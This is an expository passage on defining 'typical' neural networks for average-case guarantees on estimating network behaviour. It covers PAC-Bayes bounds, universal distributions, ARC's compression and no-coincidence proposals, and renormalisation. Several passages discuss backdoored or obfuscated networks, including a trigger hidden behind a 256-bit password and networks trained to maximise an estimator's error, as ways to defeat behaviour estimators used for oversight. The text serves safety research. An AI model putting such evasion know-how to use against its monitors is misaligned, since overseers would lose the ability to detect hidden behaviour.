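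Write R(θ) for the error rate on new examples and R̂(θ) for the error rate on m independent training examples. Choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over weights satisfies

E_{θ∼Q}[R(θ)] ≤ E_{θ∼Q}[R̂(θ)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P, and Q can depend on the data. The probability is over the random draw of the training examples, not over networks or seeds. Because the bound holds for every Q at once, it covers any training algorithm, even one designed to produce misleading results.

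P plays a different role here from the distribution in an average-case guarantee. A poor choice of P makes a PAC-Bayes bound looser but still valid, whereas Wu and colleagues' estimator may give a wrong answer, without any warning, for a network unlike those in its distribution.

For a single network, the KL term can be the length in bits of a compressed description of the weights, multiplied by 0.693. With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, a description of 100,000 bits gives a bound equal to the training error plus 0.19. A million uncompressed 16-bit weights would add about 2.4 instead, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. Ordinary testing gives a much tighter bound, since a separate test set of a million examples would add only 0.0015 to the error measured on it. The training-based bound is mainly useful for showing that a network has learned something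 general without setting any data aside.

Large language models have so many weights that these bounds were vacuous for years. In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues reported the first non-vacuous ones, for models with hundreds of millions of weights. They limited training to a small number of adjustable values, which made the models extremely compressible but poor at writing text. In 2024, Lotfi and another group of colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-weight model that people use in practice. They treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point, which gave them far more data and let them compress the model less. The 2024 bounds cover new continuations of contexts in the training data, but not entirely new documents.

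Both results concern how well a model predicts text on average. The formula above is of little help for rare failures, because with a million examples it adds at least 0.0025 even if the KL term is zero. Sharper versions exist for networks that make no errors in training, but like sampling, they need billions of examples to rule out one-in-a-billion failures and cover only inputs from the same source as those examples.

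## Can a typical network be defined without reference to training?

An average-case guarantee could cover a downloaded network with an unknown training history if its definition of "typical" didn't depend on training. Other fields also define average or typical objects, and researchers can try applying those definitions to network weights.

### Averages in the theory of algorithms

Many computing problems are intractable in the worst case but manageable on the inputs that people meet in practice. Leonid Levin proposed a theory of this difference in the 1980s. It deals with "distributional problems", which are pairs (L, D) of a problem L and a distribution D over its inputs (Bogdanov and Trevisan, *Average-Case Complexity*, 2008).

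Even when D is given, it is hard to say what "fast on average" means. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, which takes 2ⁿ steps. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the slow one adds only one step to the average. Now suppose a different type of computer needs the square of that number of steps. The slow input then takes 2²ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, which becomes exponential even though only one input is slow on either machine. Levin's definition instead requires slow inputs to become rarer the slower they are. In one formulation, some constant c > 0 must satisfy

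Pr[running time > T] ≤ (a polynomial in n) / Tᶜ.

An average of squared errors over networks has a similar weakness, because one network with a very large error can dominate it. A limit on how often errors of each size occur would be more robust.

For weights, the distributional problem would be to estimate μ(θ) when θ follows P. Levin's theory takes P as given, so it doesn't identify the typical networks. But it does sort distributions into classes. One class is the samplable distributions, which are those an efficient program with access to random bits can generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that, arguably, every distribution that occurs in nature is samplable. Training is a program of this kind, since it turns a random seed into weights. An estimator that was accurate on average for every samplable distribution would therefore cover every practical training procedure without reference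 to any particular one.

An estimator without advice probably can't do that, because a samplable distribution can also produce the obfuscated networks in ARC's argument for monitoring training.

### Adding noise to the weights

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for allocating limited resources, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs. They let an adversary choose any input, added a little random noise to it, and averaged the running time over the noise. They proved that this average is polynomial whatever the adversary chooses, so the slow inputs must be surrounded mostly by fast ones.

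For weights, the corresponding guarantee would be

for every θ: E_g[(G(θ + σg) − μ(θ + σg))²] ≤ ε²,

where g is a list of independent Gaussian numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. A very small σ makes this almost a worst-case guarantee, and a very large σ makes it a guarantee about random weights. The definition requires no knowledge of the network's history. Developers could even make the guarantee apply to the network they release, by adding the noise themselves.

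Noise removes only fragile structure, however, and the structure in trained networks is often robust. Developers routinely round weights to a few bits with little loss of performance. The four neurons discussed earlier have outputs of +1 or −1 whose product is always −1. If noise in the weights flipped each neuron's output on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the average product would be −0.98⁴, or about −0.92, and all four outputs would be +1 on about 0.5% of inputs. An estimator that ignores fourth-order cumulants would still put this at 6.25%. To bring the average product within 0.1 of zero, the noise would have to flip each neuron's output on about 22% of inputs, which would probably ruin the network. Noise in the weights also made Wu's estimates for the max-of-ten network less accurate.

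### Weighting networks by simplicity

A different approach is to count a network as typical if it is simple. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program does much better than listing them. The universal distribution gives each string the weight

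m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, explain why m is called universal. Take any distribution P that a program can approximate from below. There is then a constant c, roughly 2 to the power K(P), for which

P(x) ≤ c · m(x) for every x.

No such distribution can give a string much more weight than m does. This includes the distribution of networks that a training procedure produces, so an estimator's average error under that procedure is at most c times its average error under m. Li and Vitanyi argued that if all you know about a distribution is that an algorithm generates it, an average under m is more meaningful than an average under any other single distribution.

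For neural networks, the inequality is true but of no practical use because the constant c is so large. If the training code takes 100,000 bits, c is about 2 to the power 100,000. For a language model, the program must also contain the training text, which makes c even larger.

Li and Vitanyi's main theorem reveals a deeper problem. They proved that, under m, the average running time of any algorithm is of the same order as its worst-case running time. The proof has three steps:

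1. For each input length n, run the algorithm on every input and note the first one that takes the longest time, T(n).
2. Define a distribution P that gives weight only to these slowest inputs, one for each length.
3. A program can carry out the search, so the inequality above applies to P. For each length, m therefore puts at least a fixed share 1/c of its weight on the slowest input, and the average time is at least T(n)/c.

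The constant c depends on the algorithm but not on n. For example, the basic form of quicksort, a popular sorting method, takes about n log n steps on a random list but about n² steps on one that is already sorted. Sorted lists are simple, so m gives them a lot of weight, and the average under m grows like n².

### The network that most misleads an estimator

Li and Vitanyi's theorem concerns running time, but the same reasoning can be applied to estimation error, although this is an inference from their proof and not a result they state. For any estimator G and type of network with N weights of limited precision, one program can go through every setting of the weights, calculate μ(θ) exactly by running every input, and output the setting θ* for which G's error is largest. The program needs only the code for G, the code for the network and the number N.

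Suppose this takes 100,000 bits. Most settings of a billion 16-bit weights have a complexity of about 16 billion bits, but that of θ* is at most about 100,000 bits. Adding more weights hardly changes the bound for θ*. So as networks grow, the average squared error under m can't shrink faster than the worst-case squared error, apart from a constant factor.

That factor is about 2 to the power −100,000, so at any particular size the average could still look excellent. But if the shortest description of a language model is a billion bits long, θ* has vastly more weight under m than the language model does, so by this standard the network that most misleads G is far more typical than the networks people want guarantees for.

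The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025) considers a related average, over random programs. There are no fixed weights and no advice, and the random context c is a program. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so G's estimate must eventually converge to the right answer for all of them as its time budget grows. According to the update, G would probably have to search systematically for structure, because nobody gives it an explanation.

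### Limits on computing time

θ* has a short description, but producing it from that description requires an impossibly long search. A natural response is to count only programs that finish quickly. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t can depend on the length of x. The corresponding distribution, mᵗ, gives x the weight 2^(−Kᵗ(x)). If no fast program can find θ*, its weight may be negligible.

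*Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) describes how far this separates the average case from the worst case. An algorithm can be fast on average under mᵗ and still be very slow on inputs x for which Kᵗ(x) is much larger than K(x). The difference Kᵗ(x) − K(x), called computational depth, is large when x has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. It is small for random strings, which have no short description, and for strings that a short program prints quickly, so the algorithm must be fast on both. Each extra bit of depth multiplies the time the algorithm may take by at most a constant factor.

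Antunes and Fortnow also relate mᵗ to the samplable distributions, assuming that certain problems require very large circuits, as many theorists believe. Under this assumption, for every samplable distribution there is a polynomial time limit t for which mᵗ gives each string at least a polynomial fraction of its weight under that distribution. An algorithm is then fast on average under mᵗ for every polynomial t exactly when it is fast on average for every samplable distribution. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a version of this result that needs no unproved assumption and uses a complexity measure for programs with random bits.

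Time limits thus make simplicity a much better candidate for defining a typical network. Distributions of the form mᵗ cover every feasible training procedure and don't have to include the worst network, but they still include obfuscated networks. A short, fast program can hide a trigger in a network behind a 256-bit password. The network for each password has a tiny weight in the distribution, but there are 2²⁵⁶ passwords, so the combined weight of these networks depends on the length of the program, not the password.

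Gradient descent creates another problem, because a short, fast program could use it to train a network to make G's error as large as possible. The program might not find θ*, but any network it found would have a short, fast description and so a substantial weight under mᵗ. The time limit only removes misleading networks that nobody could feasibly find. Li and Vitanyi ended their paper with the similar question of whether a distribution computable in polynomial time could make the average case as bad as the worst case for every polynomial-time algorithm.

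### Typical of what?

The candidates so far use one definition of typical for all networks, but ARC has suggested giving each network its own distribution. The advice would describe a distribution with more structure than independent Gaussian weights, chosen so that the network's actual weights look like a random draw from it. An estimator built for random weights could then be adapted to work for the new distribution.

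The idea is close to sophistication, which separates the structure in a string from its randomness. The sophistication of x is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes a set S containing x, where S must be small enough that the bits needed to pick x out of it look random. For example, a string of 1,000 bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest are coin tosses has a complexity of a little over 500 bits. A few dozen of these describe the pattern, and their number is the string's sophistication. The other 500 pick out one of the 2⁵⁰⁰ strings that fit the pattern. A completely random string has a sophistication near zero, because S can be the set of all strings.

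For a network's weights, S would describe what the network has learned, and the network would be a typical member of S. S has to be simple, because otherwise it could contain only θ, and every network is typical of the set that contains only itself. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, S might contain all weights with the learned attention and copying patterns plus random noise. Gross and colleagues found some structure in the real noise, so the network they examined was not quite a typical member of this set, and S would need a slightly longer description.

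The Alignment Research Center's progress update turns this into a plan for a case in which θ is a computer program. It calls θ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can quickly rebuild θ and then run it. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every θ that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other θ, let the advice be an efficient compression of θ. Check that it is one, then apply the first estimator to the compressed program.

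Here "typical" means "not efficiently compressible", a definition that applies to a single network and doesn't mention training. It also fits what people expect of random objects, since fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by k bits or more.

The first step is a hope that counting strings alone can't establish. Suppose an estimator fails on one random network in a million. Describing each failure by its position in a list of all the failures would save about 20 bits, but describing the list itself would probably take more than that. Some of the failures may therefore be incompressible networks on which the estimator fails by chance. Even if failures were rare enough for the savings to exceed the length of the list's description, finding an entry could take an exhaustive search, so the compression would not be efficient.

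ARC itself raises an objection based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a network begins by applying such a function to its own weights and uses the result as the weights for the rest of its computation. The stored weights might look completely random and have no efficient compression, while the weights the network actually uses are highly structured. The estimator would then need a compression of the function's output, not of the stored weights. ARC concludes that the approach does not work quite as stated. Ordinary trained networks don't transform their weights this way, but a definition meant to cover every θ has to include networks that do.

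### Is the shortest description the training program?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using human games. ARC uses it to show what a short description of a network might look like. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of AlphaZero's weights, and together take far fewer bits than the weights do.

If that is close to the shortest description, the structured distribution that AlphaZero is typical of is the one its own training program produces from random seeds. The attempt to define "typical" without training would then still depend on training. Nobody can confirm that no shorter description exists, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

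Rebuilding AlphaZero from its training program takes as long as training it did, so the program is not an efficient compression when computing time is limited. ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow training program, with each later one longer and faster than the last. Each would describe the structure visible to someone with a certain amount of computing time. ARC cites recent work by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues for a formal treatment of sophistication with limited computation.

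For a language model, the training program may not be a short description. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes about 1.1 trillion bits to list. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, a description of its training has to include that text, which takes 15 trillion bits even at one bit per token, over ten times as many as listing the weights. If the text counts as already known, the training program is short again, but then the definition of "typical" depends on the training data.

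ARC sees a connection between compressing a network and watching its training, but says it does not fully understand that connection. A robust description of a network's structure may require watching the network form, and may turn out to be a list of programs that would produce the same network. It is also unclear whether an explainer could find an efficient compression in the time that training takes.

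### Coincidences that need a reason

Another way to avoid specifying a distribution for trained networks is to start with random networks and require a reason for every large difference from them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal "no-coincidence principle", which is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to turn this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

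The conjecture uses reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all strings, each of these would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is about

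(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a thousand of the million or so inputs should produce an output ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros at the end of an input into n ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast verifier V, which receives a circuit C and some advice π, such that

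- for every C with the property P(C), some π of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If the 99% were 100%, π would be a short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to the claim that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists reject. The remaining 1% lets V accept plausible arguments that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property. If it can't distinguish these from the rest, it must accept them all, which is allowed because such circuits are rare.

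The explanation π plays the same role as the structured distribution in the compression approach, and one coincidence can have several explanations. A circuit with a five-bit output might never output 00000 because its last step sets the final bit to 1. Or the final bit might depend on only three input bits, which gives it a 1 in 256 chance of always being 1. A circuit can be typical under one explanation but not the other. Some explanations also have to include proofs. For example, a circuit that searches for counterexamples to a theorem and outputs 0 only if it finds one will always output 1 because the theorem is true. This is an argument for a single theory that combines statistical assumptions with logic, although some true explanations may have no proof at all.

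Not every unlikely fact needs a reason. Hilton wants to judge whether one does by how many bits it takes to state the fact. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten of them will occur by chance. He has said that ARC would have to give up the conjecture if P(C) turned out not to be rare among random circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture, with a plausible extra assumption, implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

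The conjecture defines typical circuits by a random baseline and atypical ones by a surprising property, without reference to training. But it covers only one property of one kind of circuit, and it concerns whether an explanation exists, not whether anyone can find it. A trained network's surprising property is its good performance, and no theorem connects that case to the one in the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the Alignment Research Center may lose confidence that neural networks can be explained in its sense of the word and change its research direction.

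### Wide networks as the baseline

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, try to replace random circuits with random neural networks. This works only if a random network behaves like a random function, with almost unrelated outputs for different inputs. They find that this requires an activation function that is nonlinear and has a mean of zero when its input is a standard Gaussian.

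ReLU has an average of 0.399, so it fails this test. If two inputs to a wide random ReLU network are uncorrelated, their correlation is 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with more layers. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats almost all inputs alike. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes correlations shrink instead. A correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers, and eventually shrinks by about 27% per layer. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, also passes the test.

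Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that no input of +1s and −1s gives an output with all n numbers negative. The rest of the conjecture is unchanged.

A simple count suggests that this property is not rare enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so on average one does. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. V would have to accept all of these, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the coordinates of each output would probably repair the statement. The expected number of all-negative results would then be 2^(n/2), and the chance of having none would be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

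Even with this repair, the outputs are not known to be independent enough. Dunbar and Aaronson rely on an approximation for wide networks and show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small. For random reversible circuits it is exponentially small, and matching that could require exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

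The result also shows that "random network" can refer to different baselines. Two networks with Gaussian weights can differ only by a constant subtracted from each ReLU, yet one behaves like a random function and the other is biased towards simple functions. A property could therefore be ordinary in the biased network even if it would be an outrageous coincidence in the other.

### Choosing a scale

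Physicists rarely need a distribution over every microscopic detail of a material, because most details don't affect its behaviour at larger scales. They use renormalisation to work out which ones do. They average over the finest details, then rescale what is left so that it can be compared with the original description. Repeating these steps makes some quantities grow and others shrink, and the shrinking ones are called irrelevant.

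A row of spins, each pointing up or down and influenced only by its neighbours, is the simplest example. Suppose neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.9. If you ignore every second spin, the remaining neighbours have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81. Repeating this gives about 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, so at large scales the spins look independent.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme that would do something similar for neural networks. They aim to describe a network at a chosen resolution and bound the effect of all finer detail, a property they call separation of scales. If networks had this property, researchers could state a guarantee for a fixed coarse description and treat the rest as noise, and any network with the same coarse description would count as similar. This would address the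 structureless noise that makes Gross and colleagues' bounds loose. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics", and they do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense.

In a material, distance or energy provides the scale. A neural network has several candidates, such as the length of text that a feature depends on, the strength of different patterns in its activity, or its layers. For image generators called diffusion models, the amount of noise is a particularly clear scale, because they learn to remove noise from pictures step by step, recovering the overall composition first and fine textures later. Nobody has yet identified a single natural scale, but Greenspan and colleagues expect that, if there is one, it will combine several of these.

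They also distinguish the scale at which a network stops representing detail from the scale that an interpretability tool imposes. A tool limited to a few features might find one for "scientist", while a larger version finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. Ideally, the tool's finest detail would match the network's. But the network's cutoff arises during training and reflects its architecture, data and optimisation, so this approach may also reintroduce a reference to training.

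Choosing the wrong scale could hide the structure that matters. In the example of four neurons with a fixed product, a method that discarded one neuron as fine detail would lose the only relationship among the four. To preserve that relationship, the method would need the same information that the advice would have to contain.
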